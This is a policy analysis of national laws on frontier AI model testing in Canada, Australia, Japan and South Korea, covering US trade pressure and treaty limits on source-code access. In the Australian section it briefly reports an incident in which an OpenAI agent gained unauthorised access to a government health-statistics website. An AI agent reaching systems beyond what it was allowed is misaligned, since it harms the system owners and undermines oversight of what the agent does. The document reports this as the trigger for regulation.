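The chatbot duties don't amount to frontier testing. The requirement to identify risks is a kind of self-assessment, but it covers the risks of people's conversations with the service. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-34* (2026) mentions chatbots that form relationships with vulnerable users, or give harmful advice while appearing authoritative. A company could probably comply by checking how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, without finding out whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen. A model that its developer uses only internally would not be a chatbot service, however dangerous its capabilities.

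The Commission would not evaluate frontier models either. In its backgrounder on the bill, the Government of Canada (2026) said the Commission would enforce safety requirements for social media and chatbot services. It might eventually hire people who can evaluate models, and Parliament could then expand its duties. Gowling WLG, another law firm, regards the bill as part of the groundwork for a wider regulatory framework meant to build public trust. But the bill was still at first reading when Parliament rose for the summer in June, so even the chatbot duties had most of the legislative process ahead of them.

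Bill C-34 is good evidence that AIDA did not return because the government chose not to revive it. DLA Piper pointed out that some of Bill C-34's features resemble those of the Online Harms Act, which lapsed in the same prorogation as AIDA. The government could therefore rebuild a lapsed digital bill when it wanted to. It justified Bill C-34 by arguing that voluntary action by digital services had not kept pace with the harm they cause. The same argument could be made about frontier developers, but the government has not made it.

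### Australia: ten guardrails

After a consultation, the Australian government reported in January 2024 a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. In September, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" covering accountability, risk management, data, testing, human control, notice to users, complaints, sharing information with other companies, record-keeping and proof of compliance.

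The guardrails would have applied to AI in high-risk settings, such as recruitment or medical screening, and to every general-purpose model. The department included general-purpose models because people can use them in ways nobody designed them for, which makes it impossible to list the risky uses in advance. It adapted its definition of these models from Canada's amendments. As in Canada, the proposal had no compute threshold, but the department asked whether some models should face fewer or different guardrails.

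Guardrail 4, the testing duty, required organisations to test a model against specific and measurable criteria before placing a high-risk system on the market, and to monitor the system once it was in use. The wording was stricter for general-purpose models, whose developers "must conduct adversarial testing for any emergent or potentially dangerous capabilities". This describes frontier testing better than anything in the Canadian text, because it covers what the model can do as well as whether its safeguards work.

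Two other guardrails would have supported it. Guardrail 9 would have required anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities to disclose the training run to the government, giving officials some warning of such models. Guardrail 10 would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had followed the other guardrails, before a high-risk system went on the market. The organisation would then have received a certificate.

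The paper did not settle whether the developer, a third party or a government body would carry out the conformity assessment. Australia would have had a self-assessment duty if developers could certify themselves, but a release condition if a regulator had to issue the certificate before a model went on sale. The paper also noted that there might not be enough qualified assessors at first, so self-certification was the more likely starting point.

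Nor did the paper say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. That depended on which of three legal routes the government chose:

- It could amend existing laws one sector at a time.
- It could pass a framework act with common definitions and guardrails, which existing regulators would enforce under their own amended laws.
- It could pass a single AI act for the whole economy, with its own enforcement arrangements.

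The choice mattered most for frontier models. The department warned that amending existing laws would allow checks before release only in sectors whose laws already provide for them, such as medicines. A general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector, so in practice a frontier testing duty needed either the framework act or the AI act.

The breadth of Australia's proposal was probably its greatest political weakness. The draft definition of a developer included anyone who adapts or combines models, so a small Australian firm that adjusted an open model for its own customers might have faced the same ten guardrails as the American company that trained it. The department asked how to reduce the burden on small businesses. A proposal limited to frontier models would have affected almost no Australian companies.

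### The withdrawal of December 2025

Ed Husic, the minister who had published the guardrails, lost his post after Labor won re-election in May 2025, and Tim Ayres replaced him as industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, recommended reviewing existing law for gaps and pausing work on the mandatory guardrails in the meantime, according to Capital Brief. It wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, partly because it expected AI to bring large economic gains.

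On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan. Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a joint statement that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks, according to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). The law firm MinterEllison concluded in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no AI act and that the government would not mandate the guardrails.

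The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), is less direct and does not mention the guardrails, even to reject them. It argues that Australia's laws are strong and mostly technology-neutral, that regulators know their own sectors best, and that this approach lets the government respond flexibly as harms emerge. It offers voluntary guidance and a new safety institute instead of a testing duty, and promises that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

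The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) rightly called the decision "a major reversal". Fifteen months earlier, the same department had said the existing regulatory system was not fit for purpose to deal with the distinct risks of AI. The plan may be right that existing laws are sufficient, but its safety chapter doesn't explain what was wrong with the earlier analysis.

Events abroad had also weakened the case for the guardrails. The 2024 paper called for Australian rules to match those of similar countries, so that companies would not face different requirements in each. It cited Canada's AIDA, Britain's promised bill, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, from which it took the idea of reporting training runs. By December 2025 AIDA had lapsed, Britain had postponed its bill twice, and President Trump had revoked the order, leaving only the EU's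 Act. Australia could still have aligned its rules with the EU's, but it could no longer say that its allies were generally moving in the same direction.

### Australia's change of course in November 2026

For most of 2026 the Australian government kept to the plan. When it replied to a Senate inquiry that had recommended a dedicated AI law, it repeated that existing legal frameworks would remain the foundation (Australian Government, 2026). In July it announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI. The promises reported in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) were about creative work and data centres.

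Later that month four ministers and two assistant ministers set out the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The main priority was a digital duty of care, a law that would make AI companies build safety into their products and address potential harm in advance. The others included privacy, workplaces, consumer law and automated decisions by government agencies. Like Canada's chatbot bill, these measures are about the products people use. The ministers mentioned frontier testing only as work the Australian institute had begun, with no legal duty on developers.

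The government's position changed on 10 November 2026, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that AI companies would have to follow "mandatory" safeguards when operating in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the measures as the government's response to an incident in June, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website for data from Australia's public health insurance scheme.

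The plan would require frontier developers to assess risks, strengthen their cybersecurity, report incidents to the government and keep the public or regulators informed about their safety frameworks. Third parties would also evaluate models. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* reported that security controls would apply during both development and deployment. A new AI safety regulator would oversee the duties and could impose significant penalties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

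If Parliament enacts these measures, Australia will have a self-assessment duty, some disclosure, and an outside check of the kind that California and New York removed from their bills. There would also be an access duty if the regulator or the Australian institute carried out the evaluations itself, and a release condition if a model had to pass an evaluation before anyone in Australia could use it. The announcement does not settle either point.

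The new plan is much narrower than the 2024 guardrails. It leaves out recruitment software, medical screening and small general-purpose models, and focuses on the few companies that make the most advanced models. It may be tougher on those companies, however, because it calls for third-party evaluation, while the 2024 paper left open whether developers could assess themselves. It also avoids placing duties on the thousands of Australian businesses that the guardrails would have covered. A government that wants a testing duty with little domestic opposition would probably design a similar plan.

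So far it is only an announcement, and EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. Albanese is therefore roughly where Britain's Labour government was in July 2024, with a sincere public promise and no bill. There are better reasons to expect a law in Australia, because he has named more specific duties than Labour did and is responding to an attack on his own government's systems.

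Companies might reasonably doubt that the current policy will last. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, quoted Charlton as saying that "regulatory certainty" was one of the country's important insurance policies. But in 26 months his government proposed mandatory rules for all general-purpose models, abandoned them, and proposed different mandatory rules for frontier developers. A firm that spent money in 2025 preparing for the guardrails would have had to stop, and may soon have to start again.

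### Japan: the draft that never reached parliament

Japan's strictest proposal came from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which led the government. In February 2024 a working group of its AI project team, under the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, published an outline for a Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI. The government would have designated certain developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, based on their models' size and purpose. It was the only one of the three proposals to target a small group of powerful developers from the start.

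Designated developers would have had to test their models in especially high-risk areas, using both their own staff and outsiders. They would also have had to share information about risks with the government, protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, and publish what their models could and could not do. The list closely followed the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in July 2023, so the team's proposal would in effect have made those commitments legally binding in Japan.

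Companies would have had to assess themselves and report regularly to the government on their compliance. The government could have demanded information, inspected their premises and ordered corrections, and breaches could have led to fines and criminal penalties. The outline left industry to develop the detailed standards, so the strength of the testing would have depended partly on the companies that had to do it.

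The outline never became a bill. The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, began considering legislation in the spring of 2024, and a study group started work that August. Their interim report of February 2025 favoured relying on existing laws and guidelines, and recommended new legal restrictions only where companies' voluntary efforts could not be expected to deal with a risk. For frontier models, this meant that the government should gather information with the companies' cooperation before considering compulsory measures.

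Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, largely on these lines. The government said that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI while many of its people were anxious about the technology, so the law had to both encourage innovation and respond to risks. The Act set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan for AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice.

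The Act places one obligation on businesses that develop or use AI, which is to cooperate with government measures (Article 7). The article attaches no penalty and doesn't say that cooperation includes testing a model or handing it over. If a developer refused to let the Japanese institute test a new model, the government could ask again or criticise the company publicly, but could not fine it under the Act.

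In December 2025, the Cabinet adopted the first national plan under the Act, which aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Act also requires the government to review how the law is working and make any changes needed. Japan could therefore add a testing duty without starting again, but it had not done so by December 2026.

### Which of them retreated?

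Australia's decision of December 2025 was the clearest retreat of the three, if "retreat" means giving up a publicly held position that the government could have kept. The government had concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough and had proposed mandatory guardrails for all general-purpose models. Labor stayed in office with a larger majority, so no election defeat or parliamentary deadlock forced the change.

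The consultation paper mostly asked which mandatory guardrails to adopt, whom they should cover and which kind of law should contain them, rather than whether to have them. The government therefore has a weak defence if it says it was only asking for views and was free to drop the idea. The November 2026 plan would restore a duty for frontier developers, so the retreat is now partial, but "withdrawn and partly promised again" will remain the right description until there is a bill.

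Canada's government retreated from the bill in June 2025, when Solomon chose not to revive it. The bill had lapsed that January, but Trudeau's resignation would have ended it however strongly his ministers supported it. Carney's new government was entitled to its own priorities, but it was still Liberal, and the previous Liberal government had told Parliament that the law was urgent. Champagne, who had signed the letter, was now Carney's finance minister.

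In Japan, a team within the ruling party wrote the outline and the government never adopted it, so there was no official position to retreat from. Britain was almost the reverse, since its government promised legislation but never published a text. Of the four countries that stopped short, only Japan has passed a general AI law, though that law is mostly about promoting AI.

The charge of regulatory chill holds only if the state would otherwise have adopted the measure. Canada had a bill before Parliament and Australia had a declared policy, so it makes sense to ask what stopped these measures. It is much less certain that Japan's LDP outline would have become law, even if no foreign government or company had objected.

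## South Korea: what its law requires and why it passed

Most of South Korea's AI Basic Act, like most of Japan's AI Promotion Act, is about building up the industry. But Article 32 of South Korea's Act requires developers of frontier models to assess and reduce risks. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026, after companies had a year to prepare.

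Most of the Act's other duties concern how people use AI. Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI, and they face stricter rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, health care and energy.

### Which models Article 32 covers

The Act left the scope of Article 32 to an enforcement decree, a set of detailed rules that the government makes without a further vote in the Assembly. Under the decree, as the ZDNet Korea journalist 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explained in November 2026, a system must meet three conditions at once:

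- its training used at least 10^26 operations in total
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Only the first of these can be settled by calculation, so a company above the compute threshold could still argue that rivals have overtaken its model or that any harm would be limited. The law's categories also overlap. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that a large model used in a hospital, for example, could count as both "high-performance" and "high-impact" and face two sets of requirements.

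The threshold follows President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's law, which both used 10^26. It is ten times the EU's, so Korea's duty covers far fewer models. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* described the group of covered models as very limited, and the Guardian reported in January 2026 that officials knew of no model anywhere that yet qualified. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of three models above the threshold by May, because a model must also meet the other two conditions.

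Any developer that Article 32 covers will probably be foreign. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. A foreign company above a certain size must appoint a representative in Korea, whose tasks include submitting the results of the company's safety measures.

### What a developer must do

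Article 32 requires the developers it covers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results of both to the minister of science and ICT.

A company whose model could write malware would have to identify that risk, judge how serious it was, train the model to refuse or take some other precaution, and watch for misuse after release. It would then report to the ministry. A competent assessment would almost certainly involve running tests, but the article requires the company to assess risks without specifying tests, and leaves the method to a ministry notice.

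The ministry has been slow to finish that notice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* described a draft in September 2025, and the ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the duty took effect. The ministry had published a safety guideline, but it was not binding, so for at least those seven months developers had a legal duty with no binding rules on how to meet it.

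The August draft sets strict deadlines for reporting incidents. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a submission from a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, reports that a developer would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident. From that report, the developer would have seven days to describe its initial response and fifteen days to explain the incident's cause, the scale of the damage, how it had removed any remaining danger and how it would prevent a recurrence. New York's law will allow 72 hours to report a critical incident. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

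### Two invented models

A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of a model's parameters, or weights, by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by six. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose two companies each train a model with 500 billion parameters. One uses 34 trillion tokens and the other uses 33 trillion.

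| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| Training tokens | 34 trillion | 33 trillion |
| 6 x parameters x tokens | 1.02 x 10^26 | 9.9 x 10^25 |
| Over Korea's compute threshold? | Yes | No |
| Duties under Article 32 | All of them, if the model also meets the other two conditions | None |

Model A's developer would have to assess and reduce the model's risks, set up the incident system and report to the ministry. Model B's developer would have none of these duties, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable. That developer would still have to tell Korean users that they were dealing with generative AI, and it would take on the high-impact duties if it offered the model for a use such as screening job applicants. Both models would be well over the EU's threshold.

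Model B could still reach the threshold, because the formula leaves out some of the computation that counts toward the legal total. The August draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Model B is 10^24 operations short of the threshold. Fine-tuning on about 330 billion more tokens would make up the difference, and data preparation could bring the model to the threshold sooner.

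The draft applies all of Article 32 to any business whose "substantial" change brings a model within its scope. A customer that fine-tuned Model B in this way would have to assess risks from the original training, which it did not carry out and may know little about, while the original developer would still have no duties under the article. BSA objected, and the objection seems right. It asked the ministry to limit the customer's duty to risks that the customer's own changes create. It also complained that the draft lets companies exclude computation that did not "substantially" contribute to performance but does not define the term. The definition could decide whether the law applies to a company 1% below the threshold.

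### The ministry, the Korean institute and the fine

The minister of science and ICT enforces the Act, coordinates AI policy and is responsible for the Korean institute, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The ministry also promotes the industry, and critics of Canada's AIDA bill called a similar arrangement a conflict of interest.

Article 12 gives the Korean institute a basis in statute, which the UK institute still lacks. But the Korean institute's task under the Act is AI safety research, and Article 32 doesn't require developers to give it their models. Developers submit a report to the minister instead.

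If the ministry suspects a breach or receives a complaint, it can investigate, inspect the company's premises and demand data. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to correct or suspend what it is doing. Only a company that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$20,700). A developer that never assessed its model would therefore be fined only if the ministry found out and the developer then disobeyed its order.

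That fine is very small for a frontier developer. Under EU law, the company in the earlier example could owe €600 million, which is tens of thousands of times as much. An order to suspend a service would matter more to a company than the fine, and most large companies do not openly defy the government of a country where they want to sell. But the fine alone would not deter a company that was willing to defy the government.

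The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing even this penalty, so the earliest it could fine anyone is January 2027. It also said it would investigate during that period only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

Amendments have not changed the duty so far. The Assembly amended the Act at the end of December 2025 and the government revised the decree in July 2026, but the changes DLA Piper lists concern other matters, such as the national AI committee, research institutes and groups who have difficulty using AI. The threshold was still 10^26 operations in November 2026.

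South Korea therefore requires companies to assess their own AI systems and report to the government. This duty is weaker on testing than the access duty Britain had promised, because Korean officials normally see only what the company reports. The law also sets no condition for release.

The EU and California already had such duties when South Korea's took effect, although Korean officials at the time called it the world's first. The European Commission could not yet enforce the EU's duty, and California's law had come into force three weeks before Korea's.

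### Why the Assembly passed it

South Korean lawmakers had tried and failed to pass an AI law before. They first introduced a comprehensive AI bill in 2021, and Hwawoo's *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024), a law firm's overview, records that a bill from 2022 lapsed. A new Assembly started again after the April 2024 election. By October its members had introduced ten AI bills, and more followed in the next few weeks.

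In November a subcommittee merged the bills into one text. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) counts nineteen bills: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored jointly by members of both. The Future of Privacy Forum counts twenty. The merger gave many lawmakers in both camps a reason to support the result, since each could point to something of their own in it.

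The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. It impeached the acting president the day after the vote. Even so, 260 of the 264 members present voted for the Act and one voted against. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls this "overwhelming bipartisan support".

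It also helped that the opposition held a majority in the Assembly and that its members had written most of the bills. In Britain and Canada, a law of this kind depended on the government of the day, and it stalled when ministers lost interest or Parliament closed. The Korean Act didn't depend on Yoon staying in office. When the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, won the presidency in June 2025, his government inherited a law that his party had helped to write.

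The Act also passed because it offered something to almost everyone. The table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists a chapter on developing the technology and the industry, with articles on training data, small businesses, start-ups, skilled workers, exports and data centres. Only six articles, 31 to 36, cover companies' duties on transparency, safety and high-impact uses. Amendments have since added three articles to the industry chapter and none to the chapter on ethics and trust. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a study for a social policy institute, 양 (2025) concluded that the law combines European and American approaches but leans towards promotion.

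Korea combined model testing with subsidies and data centres, which few people oppose, so a lawmaker who opposed Article 32 would have had to vote against all this support as well. Britain's ministers, by contrast, had tied model testing to the dispute over copyright.

The companies had their own reasons to accept a law. *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (전, 2025), a report for a pro-market think tank, found that firms welcomed clearer legal standards and the promise of more support, but worried that the definition of high-impact AI was so vague that it might cover a great deal. The report came out three months after the vote, so it is only indirect evidence of what companies told lawmakers beforehand. But the support it describes is consistent with the companies' incentives. Naver and Samsung had already promised to assess their frontier models when they signed the Seoul commitments, and a single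 national law was easier to plan for than nineteen competing bills.

The Act also left the threshold for its safety duty to be set later. Article 32 imposed the duty only on models above that threshold, so in December 2024 no Korean company could be sure that it would be affected. The figure the ministry published in September 2025 was high enough to exclude most of the world's models. The Assembly might have found it harder to agree on a number that clearly covered Naver.

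The timing was also fortunate. When Korean lawmakers voted, they knew that Trump had won the American election in November 2024, but he did not take office until 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea promulgated its Act. Within weeks, Britain was reportedly delaying its own bill because it wanted to align with the new administration. If the Korean subcommittee had needed until the spring, its members would have faced the same worry, though a bill with this much support might have passed anyway.

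Of these reasons, the industry chapter and the support from both parties probably mattered most to the law's passage. But the aim of promoting AI doesn't explain the testing duty in Article 32, because Japan's law has the same aim and no such duty. The duty seems to have made it into the law partly because a large group of lawmakers, rather than a single ministry, drafted the bills, and partly because it looked like a small burden.

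### Requests for delay

Opposition grew once companies had a date to prepare for. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker and one of the sponsors of the original nineteen bills, proposed suspending the Act's regulatory provisions for three years. The Guardian cited a survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, in which 98% of AI start-ups said they were unprepared to comply. They must have struggled mainly with the rules on labelling and high-impact AI, since no Korean start-up was close to training a model with 10^26 operations.

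American trade associations made the more detailed requests. In October 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for a moratorium of six months to a year (CCIA 2025). Two months later BSA, the software association, asked the ministry to postpone Articles 31 to 36, a delay that would have suspended every duty on companies (*「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)에 관한 의견서*, 2025). American trade officials were then more concerned with Korea's treatment of online platforms and network fees, which the two governments named in their joint statement of November 2025. The US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration tells exporters they may need to follow the AI Basic Act.

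The ministry kept the start date and all six articles. Its main concession was the grace period, which gave companies much of what a moratorium would have, since the law applied but nobody would be fined for breaking it. In January 2026 the ministry said it had kept obligations and penalties to the minimum necessary, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The high threshold of 10^26 was already in the draft the trade associations were commenting on, so it was not a concession to these particular requests.

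In March 2026 the ministry also set up a study group on improving the Act, with academics, industry associations and civil society organisations. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether compute is still the right measure, whether the safety duty should apply to models or to the systems built on them, and who should bear it. BSA argued that the ministry should therefore wait until the review was over before finishing its safety notice. That is a sensible way to avoid wasted effort, but it could also let the ministry put off the details of Article 32 indefinitely.

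More changes are likely. On 6 November 2026 the presidential AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before creating new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Amendments could strengthen or weaken Article 32, but South Korea at least has a law to amend, unlike Britain and Canada.

### Too weak or too heavy?

Before the law took effect, some Korean critics thought its draft decree would leave companies "effectively unregulated", while others thought it would damage Korea's competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*).

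The privacy lawyer Min was the sharpest of the critics who found the law too weak, calling it "all roar, no bite" in the title of *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. It is hard to disagree about Article 32, because the duty covers a handful of models at most, the developer assesses itself, and the fine is small, conditional and suspended.

Some of the weakness comes from the drafting. 김 and 홍 (2026), in *인공지능기본법상 안전 개념에 대한 법적 연구*, note that the Act uses the word "safety" in several provisions but never defines it, so the extent of the safety duty is uncertain. If a developer checked its model for offensive language but not for cyberattacks, the ministry would have to argue from the general wording about life, physical safety and rights that this was not enough. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was still unclear which companies owed which duties,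 and that people harmed when an AI system acts by itself had no adequate route to compensation (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, thought the law too heavy. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) praised the industrial policy but called labelling and compute thresholds blunt tools, and said the Act should judge how firms' systems perform instead of burdening firms with reporting on their processes. The complaint about thresholds is fair, as Models A and B illustrate, but it does not show that the law is too strict. A compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model, for instance if its developer found a way to train it with less compute. Judging performance would mean testing models, which would probably require a stronger duty than Article 32.

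BSA's criticism of the incident rules is more practical. The draft notice defines an incident partly by reference to fundamental rights, and the Korean constitution protects many of these, including privacy, property and the choice of an occupation. A company might therefore have 24 hours to report a chatbot's false statement about someone. BSA warned that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks, to have fewer incidents to report. That would be a serious failure in a law that relies on companies to assess themselves. BSA proposed limiting reports to deaths, serious injuries and major damage to property, but this would leave out the near misses that Britain wants to learn from.

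## Did pressure from the United States stop the laws?

South Korea passed its AI law just before Donald Trump returned to the White House, while Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan made most of their decisions afterward. American pressure is therefore an obvious explanation for the difference. The explanation rests on four premises:

1. Washington threatened to impose costs on countries that regulated American technology companies.
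2. The threats covered duties to test AI models, and not only digital taxes and rules for online platforms.
3. Governments changed their plans because of the threats.
4. Without the threats, the laws would have passed.

The conclusion needs all four, and the evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### What Washington threatened

Trump signed the first AI order of his second term on 23 January 2025. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) set a policy of enhancing America's "global AI dominance" and required American agencies to find and undo anything done under President Biden's 2023 order that stood in the way. It made no threats against other countries, but it affected them indirectly by helping to dismantle an American precedent that Australia's guardrails paper had relied on.

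The threats began a month later with a White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). Trump promised tariffs and other responses wherever a foreign government subjected American companies to a fine, tax or "other burden" that was discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer their money or intellectual property abroad. He told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of Britain and five other countries, and whether to challenge Canada's. Those investigations fall under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the Representative to put tariffs on a country's exports after finding against it. American companies would also get a way to report foreign rules that harmed them.

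On 25 August 2025 Trump went further, complaining in a social media post that digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations were all designed to harm American technology (Butler 2025, for Euronews). He threatened to impose "substantial additional Tariffs" and restrict exports of American chips unless countries removed such measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. The chip threat mattered to any government that wanted to build AI data centres, because most such centres run on American-designed chips.

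Washington clearly threatened retaliation. The memorandum listed British and Canadian taxes. The August post named no country, but the Associated Press' *Trump vows retaliation against countries with digital rules targeting U.S. tech* (2025) reported that people took it as a threat against the European Union.

### Whether the threats covered testing duties

None of these three texts mentions foreign rules on AI safety or testing. The memorandum does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" at all.

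But its general clauses are broad enough to cover a testing duty. They apply to regulations that could "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of American companies, and to any practice that could force a company to jeopardise its intellectual property. A release condition could fall under the first because it would keep a finished product off the market. An access duty could fall under the second if evaluators demanded a model's weights, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. A disclosure duty that let companies withhold trade secrets would be much harder to object to on either ground.

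Labour's narrow law would have been easier to portray as discrimination against the United States than Australia's broad guardrails would have been, because nearly all the Western companies it would have covered are American. Britain could have answered that the law would treat Chinese developers the same way and would give no advantage to British ones.

Ministers abroad also had reasons beyond these texts to expect US hostility. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance had criticised excessive AI regulation. The administration opposed AI rules at home too. In an order of 11 December 2025, it asked White House advisers to seek a federal law that would override state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A cautious trade official would probably have warned that a testing duty might provoke Washington, although none of the published threats was about such a duty.

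### The technology deals of autumn 2025

If Washington had wanted its allies to give up testing laws, the technology agreements it signed in autumn 2025 would have been a likely place to make that request. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* with Britain, dated 18 September 2025, lists "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" as an intended area of cooperation. It also provides for the UK institute and its American counterpart to improve their understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, so it supports government testing but includes no legal duty on developers.

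The agreement with Japan followed on 28 October. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) repeats the phrase about pro-innovation frameworks, adds a goal of harmonising the two countries' guidelines where applicable, and provides for "refocusing" the partnership between the Japanese and American institutes. The White House said in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) that the new focus would be on standards and metrology, the science of measurement.

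South Korea signed a similar deal the same week, with a promise to cooperate on "developing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to IANS's *S. Korea, US sign cooperation deal on AI, space, mobile networks*. The White House announcement also mentioned reducing "operational burdens for technology companies" in Korea, particularly in how they host data. Two weeks later, a trade text, the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), committed Korea to ensuring that American companies did not face unnecessary barriers in digital services laws, such as those on network fees and platforms. The fact sheet did not mention Korea's AI law, which was due to take effect within ten weeks.

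"Pro-innovation" is vague enough to fit almost any policy. A government could call a short testing law pro-innovation by arguing, as a British committee later did, that people adopt technology they trust. The British and Japanese texts also state that they create no legal obligations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) notes that the British text does not commit either government to specific changes in its laws. However, lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought it could still shape how British regulation developed.

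The lawyers' point is reasonable, because a non-binding deal can still be used as leverage. The British memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the wider trade deal with the United States. Washington reportedly paused the memorandum in December 2025, and the press reported US grievances about matters such as food standards and Britain's digital services tax. A British minister thinking about an AI bill had to consider whether it would add to those grievances.

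Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the Asian deals, stated the American position more clearly in a speech in Japan. "We reject global governance of AI innovation", he said, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. He wanted bilateral agreements instead. He was objecting to international rules rather than national testing laws, though an ally could understandably have taken his words as a hint that the United States disliked those too.

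### The source code clause

Apart from Trump's threats, trade treaties could also have restricted testing laws. Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, prohibits each country from requiring access to the source code (the text that programmers write) of another party's software as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using it. The article also protects any algorithm expressed in that code. Under the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

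As an exception, a regulatory body or court may require a company to make its code available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Most testing duties would not breach the article, because evaluators seldom need source code. Suppose Canada had required a developer to assess a model that might write malware. Under a disclosure or self-assessment duty, no code would leave the company. Under an access duty, Canadian officials could send the model thousands of requests through an ordinary interface and examine its answers without seeing how it worked inside.

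A demand for weights is a harder case. Training produces the weights and nobody writes them, so they do not look much like source code. A developer could argue that the weights and the code together express an algorithm. Even if it won that argument, officials could rely on the exception if they were examining a particular model.

A release condition would run the greatest risk of breaching the agreement, because it is by definition a condition for sale. If Canada refused to let any model onto the market until officials had read its code, the developer could argue that a routine check on every product is not a "specific" examination. Canada could reply that each model gets its own examination, and could also invoke the agreement's exception for essential security. A duty to show code to a private auditor would be harder to defend than a duty to show it to officials, since the exception for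 specific examinations covers only regulators and courts. Canada's AIDA amendments required an outside assessment but did not require the assessor to see source code.

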